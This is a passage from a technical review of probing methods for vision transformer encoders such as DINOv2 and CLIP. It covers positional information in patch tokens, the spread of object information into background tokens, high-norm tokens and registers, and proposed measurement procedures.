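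The class token and registers (extra tokens that serve as scratch space) were a second source of position information. When patches could not attend to them, accuracy after four layers was still 72% to 91% at the edge but dropped further in the middle. DINOv3, which has a class token and four registers, lost the most, with exact-position accuracy falling from 31.9% to 5.5%.

Setting the row rotations to zero in every layer reduced the row probe to chance but left the column probe within about seven points of its original accuracy. Setting all rotations to zero removed both coordinates. Rotations are therefore the only source of position in these encoders, but position is hard to remove because they act in every layer. With rotations switched off in only the first six layers, 50% to 71% of the lost spatial structure, as measured by SSDC, returned by the input to the last layer. In the encoders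 with absolute encoding, exact-position accuracy rose by no more than 1.5 points after the positional features were removed, because these encoders add position only once.

Position also affects these models' predictions. In three classifiers with absolute encoding, swapping each patch's positional features with those of the patch at the same position in another image kept the positions correct and lowered ImageNet accuracy by at most 0.7 points. Swapping the features between different patches of one image scrambled the positions and lowered accuracy by a further 24 to 31 points, although the pixels had not changed. An encoder that relies this heavily on position probably keeps it through at least part of the network.

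How well a probe decodes position is still a poor guide to how much the model needs it. One encoder in the study used both schemes. Turning off its rotations slightly raised the accuracy of the exact-position probe after four layers, from 85.1% to 88.6%, but reduced classification accuracy from 80.5% to 37.4%.

### Ramps in micrographs

*What DINO saw* instead uses images in which position should not matter. The main set is 100 electron micrographs of powders, fibres and similar materials, which have no top, bottom or central subject. Two further sets contain 100 photographs of everyday textures and 100 images of random noise.

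For each image separately, the experimenters fitted a linear regression from the last layer's patch tokens to a ramp, a value that rises smoothly from 0 to 1 across the image. They used left-to-right, vertical, diagonal and radial ramps. They trained the regression on about 2.5% of the patches and measured its predictions on the rest by $R^2$, the share of the ramp's variance that the predictions explain. For the small DINOv2 encoder, $R^2$ was about 0.8 or higher for all of the ramps. A few individual output channels were almost pure ramps, whatever the image showed. When the experimenters replaced the ramp with random values as a check, $R^2$ was low.

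To compare encoders, they predicted the horizontal and vertical coordinates together:

| Encoder | Position encoding | Micrographs | Textures | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO, base | absolute | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| DINOv2, small | absolute | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.89 |
| DINOv2, base | absolute | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.89 |
| DINOv3, small+ | rotary | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Masked autoencoder | absolute | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
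| Segment Anything | absolute | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.91 |
| Supervised ViT | absolute | 0.07 | −0.01 | −0.05 |
| DeiT (supervised) | absolute | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| CLIP | absolute | 0.12 | 0.03 | −0.06 |
| EVA02 | rotary | 0.09 | −0.23 | −0.10 |

A negative $R^2$ means that the regression did worse on the test patches than always guessing the mean. The encoders trained without labels all score high, and most of those trained on labels or captions score near zero. Segment Anything, which outlines objects, is the exception. It was trained first as a masked autoencoder and then on labelled outlines, so its score could come from either stage. The type of position encoding does not determine the score, since the two rotary encoders have the highest and nearly the lowest scores on micrographs.

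The experimenters then tried to remove the bias. Setting the four most positional channels of DINOv2 to zero lowered $R^2$ only from 0.86 to 0.84. Next, they replaced the position encoding with ALiBi, which lowers the attention score between two patches in proportion to their distance. They measured distance as if the image wrapped around at its edges, so no patch lies at a border, and fine-tuned the network to reproduce the original DINOv2's features. $R^2$ fell to −0.06 on micrographs and 0.26 on textures, while a control version with a fixed absolute encoding relearned the bias. On a standard segmentation benchmark, a linear probe did about as well on the new features as on the old ones (0.769 against 0.762, where 1 is perfect overlap with the true regions).

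The new encoder's features lose coherence on large objects at high resolution, and in one test it needed about three times as much memory. A more basic problem for anyone studying what DINOv2 represents is that the fine-tuned network is a different encoder. Its results can suggest how much a task depends on position, but they are not results about DINOv2.

### Why the studies disagree

Estimates of how much position DINOv2's patch tokens carry can differ widely. *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (2026) probed exact position on 5,000 ImageNet photographs and found that accuracy in DINOv2 and in a supervised ViT fell to about 20% in the deepest layers. In *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025), a similar probe on DINOv2 was accurate up to layer 8, after which its accuracy collapsed. Yet *What DINO saw* gives DINOv2 a high score at the last layer and the supervised ViT a score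 near zero.

Part of the disagreement is about precision. On a 14-by-14 grid, a regression that is typically off by 1.8 patches in each direction has an $R^2$ of 0.80. If its errors are normal and independent, rounding its predictions gives the exact patch only about 5% of the time. A probe with an exact-position accuracy of 20% can therefore still estimate a patch's position closely. *Into the Rabbit Hull* also reports that the part of the feature space that encodes position shrinks to two dimensions by DINOv2's final layers, enough for a smooth left-to-right and top-to-bottom coordinate but not for 256 separate codes. The smooth coordinate is often enough for leakage, because a probe can use a pattern such as "mugs are low in the frame" without the exact patch.

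How much position the patch tokens carry also depends on the layer, and the trend with depth differs between encoders. In *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models* (Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig, 2026), linear classifiers recovered row and column from the early layers of CLIP and of InternViT, another encoder trained on images and text, but largely failed by the final layers. DINOv3 shows the opposite trend. *What DINO saw* found that its individual channels become more positional with depth, and *AutoRASOR* (2026), which describes an automated electron microscope, reports the same trend in the similarity between DINOv3 patch tokens on 45 micrographs. Probes on intermediate layers often give the best accuracy on spatial tasks, but the tokens they use may therefore carry far more position than the last layer's in one encoder and less in another.

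The measured $R^2$ also depends on whether the probe is trained and tested on the same image. When *What DINO saw* fitted the regression on one micrograph and applied it to another, $R^2$ for DINOv2 fell from 0.80 to 0.59, and on a texture image it was 0.49. An object probe is trained on some photographs and tested on others, so only position signal that carries over between images can leak into its score, which makes 0.59 more relevant here than 0.80.

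Fitting within one image also leaves very little training data. A micrograph of 600 to 800 pixels per side has roughly 1,800 to 3,200 patches of 14 pixels, so 2.5% is about 45 to 80 patches, while each patch has 384 features in the small DINOv2 and 768 in a base-size encoder. With so few examples, a regression can recover position only if position accounts for much of the variation between patches. The probes of Mannes and colleagues used 1,000 images with 196 tokens each, enough to find a faint signal. This difference in training data may explain why the supervised ViT scores near zero in one study while label-trained encoders score from 8% to 91% in the other, although the checkpoints and images differ too. A low score in the table above is therefore weak evidence that a probe trained on thousands of photographs would find no position.

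Finally, some studies measure the share of variance that position accounts for, which can be small even when position is easy to decode. If position makes up 2% of the tokens' variance, the cosine similarity between two tokens will hardly depend on it, but a linear probe can still decode it perfectly if the content varies little along the same directions. In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, position correlated with roughly the third to fifth largest components of variation among an image's tokens, not with the largest. In *INSID3*, Cuttano, Trivigno and colleagues (2026) matched DINOv3 tokens between unrelated images and found that patches on the left of one image spuriously resembled patches on the left of the other, above all in plain background areas. The effect was markedly weaker in DINOv2, but position is easy to decode from DINOv2 even where the signal is too small to disturb the matching,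 so it can still confound a probe.

### A procedure for measuring position

The measurement should use the same encoder, layer, image size and preprocessing as the object probe, because the amount of position information varies with at least the encoder and layer. The best images are the study's own photographs with their patches shuffled. The first linear map in a standard vision transformer handles each patch separately, so a researcher can cut a photograph into patch-sized tiles, shuffle them and encode the result without access to the model's code. Each photograph needs a new shuffle, because the probe could learn where a fixed shuffle moves each tile.

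Shuffled photographs, micrographs and noise are all unlike the encoder's training images. DINOv2's higher scores on noise than on textures suggest that position stands out more when there is little else to represent. It therefore helps to run the probe on the unshuffled photographs too. The result will include whatever the content reveals about position, so it won't cleanly measure the encoding, but it will show how much position information an object probe could extract from the tokens it actually receives. White or black images are a poor substitute because a rotary encoder without extra tokens would produce the same token for every patch in such an image. They can still be informative in other encoders. *Mutual Enhancement Between Global Tokens and Patch Tokens* (2026) reports that patches at the left and right edges stood out on white, black and noise images.

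Two linear classifiers, one for the patch's row and one for its column, can test for exact position, and a ridge regression that predicts both coordinates can test for approximate position. The probes should be trained on one set of photographs and tested on another, with the regularization penalty chosen on a third. If the main study uses an MLP probe, the position probe should also be an MLP.

The position probe also needs to pool tokens the same way the study does. Averaging the mug's four tokens weakens the information specific to each patch and keeps the position information they share. The centre of an object's footprint can therefore be easier to decode than the position of a single patch, and a probe on single tokens would then understate the leakage.

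The most useful scores to report are row and column accuracy alongside the chance level, $R^2$ on new photographs, and the typical error in patches. Rotary encoders need separate figures for edge and interior patches, because an average over the whole grid could describe neither. A researcher can also run the probe with the position encoding switched off, if the code allows it. In tests by Mannes and colleagues, this brought exact-position accuracy to 0.5% or 0.6% for absolute encoding, and row and column accuracy to about 8% for rotary encoding, both close to chance. A clearly higher figure would mean that the shuffle had failed or the data split was faulty.

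### When position predicts the label

Position, even when perfectly decodable, is a problem only if it is related to the label, as it usually is in natural photographs. Sky tends to be at the top and floors at the bottom because of gravity and because people usually hold cameras upright. Photographers aim at their subject, so objects tend to appear near the centre, with background at the edges.

Modest regularities in where objects appear can make position alone predictive of the label. Suppose the footprints of mugs lie on average three rows lower than those of other objects, with a standard deviation of three rows for both. With equal numbers of each, a rule based only on the row is right 69% of the time. Now suppose the task is to tell object patches from background patches on a 14-by-14 grid, where objects cover half of the 64 patches in the central 8-by-8 block and 5% of the 132 patches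 around it. Labeling every central patch "object" and every other patch "background" gives a balanced accuracy of 81% without any information about the image.

Small training sets can create such a correlation by accident. *What DINO saw* gives an example from materials science, where researchers label a few strokes on a micrograph and train a classifier to label the rest. Because the strokes mark each material in only a few places, the classifier can learn those positions. In the paper's test images, a classifier with DINOv2 features failed to predict some materials in the centre or at the bottom. On a benchmark with five training images, it initially scored 0.29, compared with 0.57 using the ALiBi features. With more labels, the scores rose to 0.69 and 0.75.

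A *coordinates-only baseline* measures the correlation directly in the study's own photographs, so the researcher need not rely on general statements about sky and ground. The researcher trains a classifier on the same labels and data split, but gives it only each patch's row and column. The baseline takes minutes to run because it needs no encoder.

In the example with objects in the central block, the baseline has to be flexible enough to separate centre from edge. Logistic regression on row and column would score 50%, since no straight line across the grid separates the two. Adding the squares and the product of the coordinates fixes this. A more general baseline replaces each patch token with a one-hot vector of length 196 that marks the patch's position, then pools these vectors and trains the probe as in the main study. This shows roughly what a linear probe could achieve if the tokens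 held exact position and nothing else. For a footprint of several patches, though, the pooled vector also records the footprint's shape, and a classifier might recognise a mug by its silhouette. Comparing this baseline with a second one that uses only the centre of the footprint shows how much of the score comes from shape.

If the mug probe scores 90% and a well-fitted coordinates-only baseline scores 60%, position alone cannot explain the result, though the remaining 30 points may still come from the background or from information that attention has brought in from other patches. If the baseline scores 88%, these photographs cannot show whether the probe uses position or other information in the tokens. A related control is to read the tokens of a blank image at the same patches. Here the coordinates pass through the encoder, so the score depends on how much position the tokens carry as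 well as on how the labels vary with position.

When the baseline is high, the researcher can drop or reweight photographs until mugs and other objects are equally common in each part of the grid, then rerun the baseline, which should fall to chance. Another option is to crop the photographs so that each kind of object appears in the same range of places, though cropping also changes how much background is visible.

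A shift test works on a probe that is already trained. *What DINO saw* shifted each test image horizontally or vertically, wrapping content that left one edge around to the opposite edge, and then shifted the features back before applying a segmentation probe. The score with DINOv2 hardly changed, from 0.762 to 0.760. The probe had a large and varied training set and had evidently learned to ignore most of the position information in its input. Turning the images upside down lowered the score to 0.476, but the score also fell to 0.482 in a version of the encoder with no position encoding, so most of that loss probably comes from the unfamiliar appearance of upside-down objects. A shift is the better test because it moves objects while barely changing how they look.

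## Measuring how far object information spreads

An encoder may hold information about the mug only in the tokens that cover it, or it may broadcast that information across the image. To find out which, researchers have to measure how well tokens elsewhere predict the mug's class.

### A copy at one tenth strength

Suppose class information lies along a single direction in feature space. A token on the object has a component of +1 along this direction if the object is a mug and −1 if it is a kettle. Wall tokens start with no class signal. All tokens also vary along this direction for reasons unrelated to class, with a standard deviation of 0.05. Each layer adds to every token a weighted average of the previous layer's tokens.

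Token A lies on the wall beside the object. In each layer it takes 10% of its update from the object token and the rest from wall tokens that carry no signal. Token B lies further away and never attends to the object, but takes 10% of its update from token A. If the object token itself stays the same, the strength $s$ of the class signal after one and two layers is

$$s_A^{(1)}=0.1,\qquad s_A^{(2)}=0.1+0.1\times 1=0.2,$$
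$$s_B^{(1)}=0,\qquad s_B^{(2)}=0+0.1\times 0.1=0.01.$$

If the unrelated variation is normal and stays at 0.05, the best linear probe is right with probability $\Phi(s/0.05)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution:

| Token | After layer 1 | After layer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Object | 100% | 100% |
| A (beside the object) | 97.7% | over 99.9% |
| B (never attends to the object) | 50% | 57.9% |

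A probe on token A is almost as accurate as a probe on the object, although the signal there is only a tenth as strong. As with position, a linear probe can detect a signal too weak to affect the cosine similarity between tokens if little else varies along the same direction.

Token B shows that information can reach a patch through an intermediary. Its signal is almost useless in a single token, but pooling can recover it. Averaging 100 tokens like B, with independent noise, reduces the standard deviation to 0.005, and a probe on that mean is right 97.7% of the time. Measurements of spread should therefore start with single tokens.

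### Class labels from single tokens

In an early test of this kind, Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (*Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, 2021) trained a separate linear classifier on the token at each grid position of a vision transformer with 32-pixel patches, using ten labelled ImageNet photographs per class. They averaged the accuracies over all positions and repeated the test at different layers.

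When an encoder was trained to classify from a class token, single patch tokens predicted the image's label poorly, even in late layers. When it was trained to classify from the average of all patch tokens, a single token from the last layer predicted the label about as well as all of them pooled. Averaging trains every patch token to contribute to the label, including those from background patches.

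Attention could have spread the information in both models. Raghu and colleagues measured how far each head's attention reaches and found a mix of short-range and long-range heads in the lowest layers, but only long-range heads in the highest. Even so, each last-layer token in the class-token model remained most similar to its own image patch, probably because each layer adds its update to the old token instead of replacing it.

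*What do Vision Transformers Learn?* (2022) reports much more spread. A vision transformer's own classification head, applied to single patch tokens without further training, was right 75.75% of the time on average and 80.16% at the best position. The paper concludes that the last layer mixes the tokens until they hold roughly the same information. A probe with only ten examples per class can easily miss a weak signal, so the poor scores in the 2021 study do not show that the class-token model kept its information local.

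Neither experiment isolates broadcast information, because a token may lie on the object itself, and a patch of water is a good clue that the label is a kind of boat. *Interpreting the structure of multi-object representations in vision encoders* (Khajuria, Dias and colleagues, 2024) came closer by using the tokens of one object to identify another. The researchers selected 16,288 photographs from COCO, a dataset with outlined objects, and sorted them into six sets. In one set, every picture shows a cat or a dog together with a bench, chair, couch or bed. They balanced the combinations so that the type of furniture does not predict the animal.

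In the last layer of a supervised vision transformer, the averaged tokens of the secondary object (the furniture) identified the main object (the animal) 88% of the time across the six sets, where chance is 50%. A single token from a random place in the picture reached 84%, and one from the main object reached 88%. In the image captioning model BLIP, the secondary object's tokens were much better at identifying the main object than the main object's tokens were at identifying the secondary one. This suggests that information about a picture's main subject spreads further than information about its surroundings.

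Part of the 88% score probably has other sources. Even when the choice of furniture is balanced, the rest of the room can help predict the animal, and patches along the edge of a cat asleep on a couch contain both cat and couch. A version of CLIP built on a convolutional network, which has no attention between patches in its main layers, still scored 80% on the same test. But convolutions also combine neighbouring regions, so the 80% does not measure background cues alone.

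Khajuria and colleagues summarise the spread as a ratio. They divide the accuracy of identifying the main object from the secondary object's tokens by the accuracy of identifying it from its own tokens. The ratio is hard to interpret because it does not fall to zero when nothing spreads. If the main object's tokens give 93% accuracy and the secondary object's tokens give 50%, which is chance, the ratio is 0.54. Subtracting chance accuracy from both figures before dividing would fix this.

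### High-norm tokens and registers

The spread can also be very uneven. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) reports that a few patch tokens in DINOv2 have a norm, or length, about ten times that of the rest. In the largest model, most tokens have a norm between 0 and 100, but 2.37% exceed 150. These *high-norm tokens* appear from about layer 15 of 40, only after a third of the training, and only in the three largest of six model sizes. They tend to lie on patches that look almost the same as their neighbours, often in plain background, and more often near the border of the image than at its centre.

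To find out what these tokens contain, the team drew one token, either high-norm or ordinary, at random from each image and trained a linear classifier to predict the image's label from it. The table gives the accuracy (%) on six of their datasets, with the class token for comparison.

| Dataset | Class token | Ordinary token | High-norm token |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 86.0 | 65.8 | 69.0 |
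| Places205 (scenes) | 66.4 | 53.1 | 55.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 99.4 | 97.1 | 99.3 |
| Aircraft | 87.3 | 17.1 | 79.1 |
| Birds | 91.3 | 18.6 | 84.9 |
| Cars | 91.5 | 10.8 | 85.2 |

The results for aircraft, birds and cars are the best evidence of broadcasting. A patch of plain sky does not show which aircraft model is in the picture, so a high-norm token that predicts the aircraft model 79.1% of the time must have received that information from elsewhere. Ordinary tokens hold little of this information, even though many of them must lie on the aircraft. On ImageNet the two kinds of token differ by only three points, but these scores are harder to interpret because many ImageNet labels are easier to guess from a fragment of the object or from its surroundings.

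High-norm tokens have also lost much of their local information. A linear probe recovered the exact position of ordinary tokens 41.7% of the time, with an average error of 0.79 patches. For high-norm tokens, its accuracy was 22.8% and its average error 5.09 patches. It was also harder to reconstruct a patch's pixels from a high-norm token. Darcet and colleagues conclude that large models learn to recognise redundant patches and reuse their tokens to store and process information about the whole image.

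Their remedy is to give the model separate tokens for this purpose, called *register tokens*. These are learned vectors that join the patch tokens at the input, take part in attention at every layer, and are discarded at the end. They retrained DINOv2, a CLIP-type model and a supervised model with four registers each, and the high-norm patch tokens disappeared. In a DINOv2 model with a single register, the register predicted the aircraft label 71.1% of the time, close to the 73.3% for the high-norm tokens it replaced.

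Registers barely changed the ordinary tokens. Accuracy on aircraft using these tokens was 15.5% without a register and 14.5% with one. In another comparison, their position was about as easy to decode with four registers (65.8%) as with none (66.3%). Using an encoder with registers therefore avoids the high-norm tokens, but probably doesn't remove any object information that attention has copied into ordinary wall tokens.

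High-norm tokens can also be removed without retraining. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) traces them to a small set of "register neurons" that write very large values into certain tokens. Redirecting these neurons' activity into an extra token makes that token act as a register. The drawback for a probing study, as with any other edit, is that the results describe the edited encoder rather than the original.

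Researchers have disagreed about whether high-norm tokens contain information about the image, because these tokens look nearly identical from one picture to the next. *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features* (Lappe and Giese, 2025) reports an average cosine similarity of 0.9989 across images for the register with the largest norm in the giant DINOv2 model. A few dimensions with very large values account for most of the token's norm and therefore for the similarity. The normalisation before the next attention step shrinks these dimensions, and a linear map can ignore them. A linear probe can therefore find image-specific information that cosine similarity misses, if researchers first standardise the tokens so that the large dimensions do not interfere with training.

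### Lazy aggregation

In *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, Shi, Yu and Yang (2026) argue that high-norm tokens are a late symptom of a wider problem. They propose that training on whole-image labels or captions rewards a shortcut they call *lazy aggregation*, in which the encoder spreads information about the object into the many background patches and then builds its summary of the image from those patches.

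They measure it with a *Patch Score*, the cosine similarity between a patch token $x_i$ and the class token $c$:

$$S_i=\frac{x_i\cdot c}{\lVert x_i\rVert\,\lVert c\rVert}.$$

*Point-in-Box* is the share of ImageNet photographs, each with one annotated object, in which the highest-scoring patch lies inside the box around the object. Convolutional networks have no class token, so the average of all positions takes its place.

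| Training | Convolutional network | Vision transformer | Transformer with registers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | 68.4 | 42.7 | 41.5 |
| DINO | 71.1 | 45.3 | – |
| Captions | 53.9 | 39.8 | 37.6 |

Registers removed the high-norm tokens but did not raise Point-in-Box. The original DINO model has no high-norm tokens, and its score is low too.

Neither measure shows how much object information the background holds. The chance that a random patch falls in the box equals the box's share of the image, so if boxes cover 40% of the average image, a Point-in-Box score of 42.7% is close to chance. Point-in-Box also depends on a single patch per image, and a copy of the object information at one tenth strength would barely affect a background patch's Patch Score. The comparison between architectures isn't quite equal either, because the convolutional network's summary is an average of the features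 it is compared with.

Shi and colleagues provide stronger evidence from a masking experiment. They ranked the patches of each image by Patch Score in a supervised encoder, blanked out some of them in the input, and classified the image again. Removing the highest-scoring half did not reduce accuracy and sometimes raised it by about a point, while removing the lowest-scoring 70% reduced it by up to 60 points. The model evidently did not need the pixels of the patches whose tokens most resembled the image summary, so that resemblance probably came from information copied from other patches.

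In the first of two further experiments on possible causes, the team enlarged the patches from 16 to 28 pixels, which reduced the proportion of background tokens by about 10%. Point-in-Box rose from 0.44 to 0.52, while classification accuracy fell from 62% to 55%. The supervision was the same in both models, although the team presents this as a test of whole-image supervision. The larger patches changed the number of tokens, the detail in each one and the quality of the classifier, any of which could have affected the Point-in-Box score.

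The second experiment limited how far attention can reach. In a small vision transformer, the team replaced attention over the whole image with attention inside windows of size 4:

| Layers with windows | Classification accuracy (%) | Point-in-Box (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3 | 50.1 |
| 1, 5, 9 and 11 | 71.7 | 52.1 |
| All | 63.9 | 59.8 |

This is a more direct test, because windows block the long-range copying that the explanation requires. The drop in accuracy still complicates the result, but the partial version lost only 0.6 points and gained 2 points on Point-in-Box.

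The team's remedy changes how training builds the image summary. For each feature, it averages only the patches whose values are most stable under a smoothing filter. Point-in-Box rose from 42.7% to 55.1% with labels and from 44.5% to 69.7% with DINO. Some of this gain may come from how the summary is now defined, since an average of selected patch tokens will tend to resemble them. Local information also improved greatly in a separate test that does not have this problem. When the team labelled regions in photographs by comparing patch tokens with text, the overlap with the true regions rose from 49.0% to 75.0% for a base-size CLIP model on one benchmark.

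### The route through the class token

The class token exchanges information with every patch, so it gives information about the mug a short route to the wall patches. Ma and colleagues argue that this route is an upstream cause of high-norm tokens and that encoders should restrict it.

They support the argument with the simplified transformer in which each patch token adds a share of the class token and shares of the other patch tokens. Suppose the class token keeps its direction and doubles in length at every layer, and every patch gives it an attention weight of at least $\varepsilon$. Let $\rho_\ell$ be the largest distance between any patch token and the class token at layer $\ell$, divided by the length of the class token. Then

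$$\rho_{\ell+1}\le\left(1-\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\right)\rho_\ell.$$

With $\varepsilon=0.1$, the bound shrinks by 5% per layer and reaches 29% of its starting value after 24 layers. Small weights repeated over enough layers can therefore make all patch tokens resemble the class token. The paper acknowledges that the model does not explain why only a few tokens reach such large norms.

To get evidence from a real encoder, the team ran the large DINOv2 model on 100 photographs with outlined objects. They defined "rogue" tokens as background tokens that received more attention from the class token in the last layer than any object token did. The rogue tokens' attention to the class token rose first, peaking at 0.40 around layers 13 to 15. Their norms rose sharply from about layer 17, and the class token began to attend to them strongly around layers 18 to 20.

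The order of events does not establish causation, so the team also capped the attention from each patch to the class token and redistributed the excess among the other tokens. They kept the patch groups the same throughout.

| Cap | Norm, rogue | Norm, object | Norm, other background | Class token's attention to rogue tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 523.0 | 56.7 | 53.8 | 0.286 |
| 0.3 | 354.3 | 55.3 | 52.6 | 0.247 |
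| 0.2 | 288.8 | 54.5 | 51.8 | 0.216 |
| 0.1 | 173.1 | 52.8 | 50.3 | 0.139 |
| 0 | 124.1 | 51.3 | 49.3 | 0.115 |

The steady decline is good evidence that the class token contributes to the high norms in this model. The class token does not fully explain them, because rogue tokens still had more than twice the norm of other tokens with the route closed. The effect also varies between encoders, as closing the route reduced the norm of rogue tokens by 89% in the giant DINOv2 model but by only 18% in a large CLIP-type model.

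The experiment measures norms and attention, not how well a background token predicts the object's class. It also doesn't stop wall patches from attending directly to mug patches, or to other patches that have done so. In an encoder without a class token, such as SigLIP, object information can reach background patches only through this patch-to-patch attention.

Ma and colleagues then tried three repairs: masking, which closes the route without changing any weights; surgery, which removes directions associated with the class token from the values that patches send in attention; and fine-tuning the encoder with a penalty on unusually large attention to the class token. They tested DINOv2 on finding the main object in photographs without labels. The table gives the percentage of images from one dataset in which the method located an object.

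| Encoder | Large DINOv2 | Giant DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 60.1 | 52.4 |
| Trained with registers | 65.6 | 64.8 |
| Registers added afterwards | 64.6 | 62.2 |
| Masking | 61.7 | 62.1 |
| Surgery | 66.3 | 65.3 |
| Fine-tuning | 65.7 | – |

These results show that limiting the route can work about as well as registers. Its lead over them is below one point, and the threshold was chosen separately for each method to maximise the reported score, so a difference of this size means little. The gains were clearer in the CLIP-type model, where masking alone raised the overlap between labelled and true regions from 33.4% to 40.5% on one benchmark, and fine-tuning raised it to 45.1%.

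The paper also suggests that registers may not suffice at larger scales. Its evidence is indirect. DINOv3 has registers, but its developers still needed an extra training loss to stop the patch features from deteriorating during long training runs, and the deterioration could have other causes. *Unsupervised Semantic Segmentation Facilitates Model Understanding* (Yu, Franzen and colleagues, 2026) attributes the large DINOv3 model's weak segmentation results to strong positional effects in its tokens.

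### Counting what attention transmits

Norms and similarities measure the spread of information only indirectly. Murphy made the amount itself measurable by training small vision transformers with an information bottleneck after each of their 36 attention heads. The bottleneck turns the head's update for a patch into a random code $z$ with a learned mean and variance, and the patch receives only what a decoder can recover from the code. Training minimises

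$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}}+\beta\sum_{\text{heads, patches}}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z\mid\text{update})\,\Vert\,p(z)\big),$$

where $p(z)$ is a fixed normal distribution and $\beta$ sets the price of communication. The average divergence is an upper limit on the information that passes through, in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). If a head sends the same message whatever the image shows, its code can match $p(z)$ and costs nothing.

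Attention added nine points of accuracy in this design. Communicating about one nat for every ten patches was enough to gain one or two of those points, and increasing this to one nat per patch gained roughly two more. The remaining five or so points required far more communication because accuracy grew approximately with the logarithm of the information communicated.

Answering "is there a mug?" takes 0.69 nats if yes and no are equally likely, and identifying one of 100 equally likely classes takes 4.6 nats. At one nat per patch, attention could therefore have sent every patch the answer about the mug, but not the full class label.

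The first information to spread was evidently a statistic about texture, not the object's class. Under the strongest penalty, only one head remained active, and it appeared to signal whether a patch was part of a repeated pattern. Murphy tested this by pasting copies of a patch elsewhere in the image, and the head's message changed more as the number of copies rose from 4 to 16 to 64. Such a texture statistic could come from the background as easily as from the object.

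The method is seriously limited for probing studies because it requires training a new model from scratch with the bottlenecks in place, so it cannot measure how much information attention has spread in an existing DINOv2 or SigLIP encoder. A model trained without a penalty on communication may spread much more information than necessary.

### Competing explanations

The explanation that models reuse uninformative patches is consistent with where high-norm tokens appear, their loss of local detail, and how easily registers replace them. But it explains little about how object information spreads in ordinary tokens, because DINO has a low Point-in-Box score without any high-norm tokens, and registers barely change the ordinary tokens of DINOv2.

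The cleanest evidence on the role of image-level training is still a 2021 comparison by Raghu and colleagues. They changed how the model combined its tokens for classification, and little else except the learning rate, and single tokens went from poor predictors of the label to good ones. This seems to conflict with lazy aggregation, since the class-token model had more local tokens, but the measurements differ. The 2021 probes averaged over all positions, whereas Point-in-Box depends on the one patch most similar to the class token. A model in which a few background tokens hold a summary of the image and the rest stay local would look good on the first measure and bad on the second.

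Architecture also matters, because information cannot reach distant patches without a route. Restricting attention to windows and capping attention to the class token each reduced the symptoms. The cap helped much less in the CLIP-type model than in DINOv2, which suggests that the same architecture can spread information by different routes after different training.

These explanations are compatible. Most plausibly, image-level losses reward a summary of the whole picture, attention can distribute that summary across patches, and large models can conveniently store it in uninformative ones. However, these explanations don't let a researcher predict how much information about a mug a particular encoder will hold in its wall tokens at a particular layer.

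### A distance curve for the mug

Pairs of images that differ only in the object are best for measuring the spread. A researcher can paste a mug into one copy of a photograph and a kettle into the same place in another, without shadows or reflections. Every pixel outside the area the two objects cover is then identical, so the background cannot predict the label. The background tokens entering the first layer are also identical within each pair, so a probe on one of them must give the same answer twice and score exactly 50%. Any other score there means the images or the code contain an error. Above-chance accuracy at a background token in a later layer can only come from information that attention has brought from the object.

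Pasted objects look unnatural, so it is worth repeating the test on ordinary photographs with scenes balanced across the two labels. Balancing is never perfect, so the researcher would need to measure separately how well the remaining background predicts the label.

Distance can be measured as the number of steps, diagonals included, from a patch to the nearest patch of the object's area. On the 14-by-14 grid, with the mug in rows 9 and 10 and columns 7 and 8, there are 12 patches at distance 1 and 14 at distance 8. Every patch at distance 7 or 8 lies in the top two rows, so a change in accuracy there might reflect position rather than distance. Placing the objects in many different parts of the frame, with the same set of places for both labels, avoids this problem.

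For each layer and distance, the researcher draws one token per image, standardises it and trains a linear probe. Both images in a pair contribute the token at the same position and go into the same split. The number of training images should be the same at every distance, since otherwise probes with more training data will look more accurate. The researcher then plots accuracy against distance, with one line per layer. If the information stays local, accuracy falls to 50% just outside the object. The lines for later layers stay high to the edge of the image if attention has broadcast the information across it.

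Probing 12 layers at eight distances outside the object gives 96 background accuracies. If each comes from 1,000 independent test images and nothing has spread, the standard error is about 1.6 points, and the highest of the 96 will be about 54% even though chance is 50%. A consistent pattern across neighbouring layers and distances is therefore better evidence of spread than a single high value.

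Tokens can differ greatly in signal strength and still give high accuracy. Token A, for example, scored 97.7% with a tenth of the object's signal. Harder labels make these differences easier to detect. In the tests by Darcet and colleagues, ordinary and high-norm tokens were only 2.2 points apart on the ten broad categories of CIFAR-10 but 62 points apart on aircraft. Likewise, a probe that distinguishes 20 similar mugs would show a decline with distance that a probe that only separates mugs from kettles might miss.

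Another useful test is to apply the probe trained on the object's own tokens to the background tokens without retraining. If it still detects the object there, it cannot be used to locate the object. If only probes trained on the background tokens succeed, the background holds the information in a different form, and the original probe may still localise the object well. Neither result shows whether the encoder uses the information in the background tokens. Testing that would require intervening on those tokens.

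High-norm tokens need a separate curve because they can distort the main one in both directions. If 2% of tokens each contained enough information to identify the object perfectly and the rest contained none, single-token accuracy would average only 51%, and the broadcast would be easy to miss. A readout that pools the whole background would include all of these tokens, and if their norms were ten times the usual size, they would make up about 17% of the summed norms. They also tend to lie near the image border, so a few could make accuracy rise again far from the object.

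The cutoff for high-norm tokens should come from a histogram of token norms for the encoder and layer being studied. In the giant DINOv2 model, the histogram has two humps, and a cutoff of 150 falls between them. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* instead marks the top 2% of tokens in each model, which makes models easier to compare but marks tokens even in an encoder that has no unusual ones. If the histogram has a single hump, the researcher can report that and leave all tokens in one curve. If it has two, the researcher should report the share of high-norm tokens at each distance alongside their accuracy.

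## Measuring what the background alone predicts

Erasing a mug from a photograph of a desk before encoding it separates background cues from broadcast information. The desk can still be used to predict a mug, but attention cannot copy information from an object that isn't in the input. Using the desk's tokens from the original photograph doesn't separate the two, because those tokens may already depend on the mug. *Object Context Leaves a Halo* (2026) compared the tokens of the same pixels in a full image and in a crop. In DINOv2 models with registers, the tokens of background next to an object changed 8% to 20% more than those of distant background at the same place in the frame.

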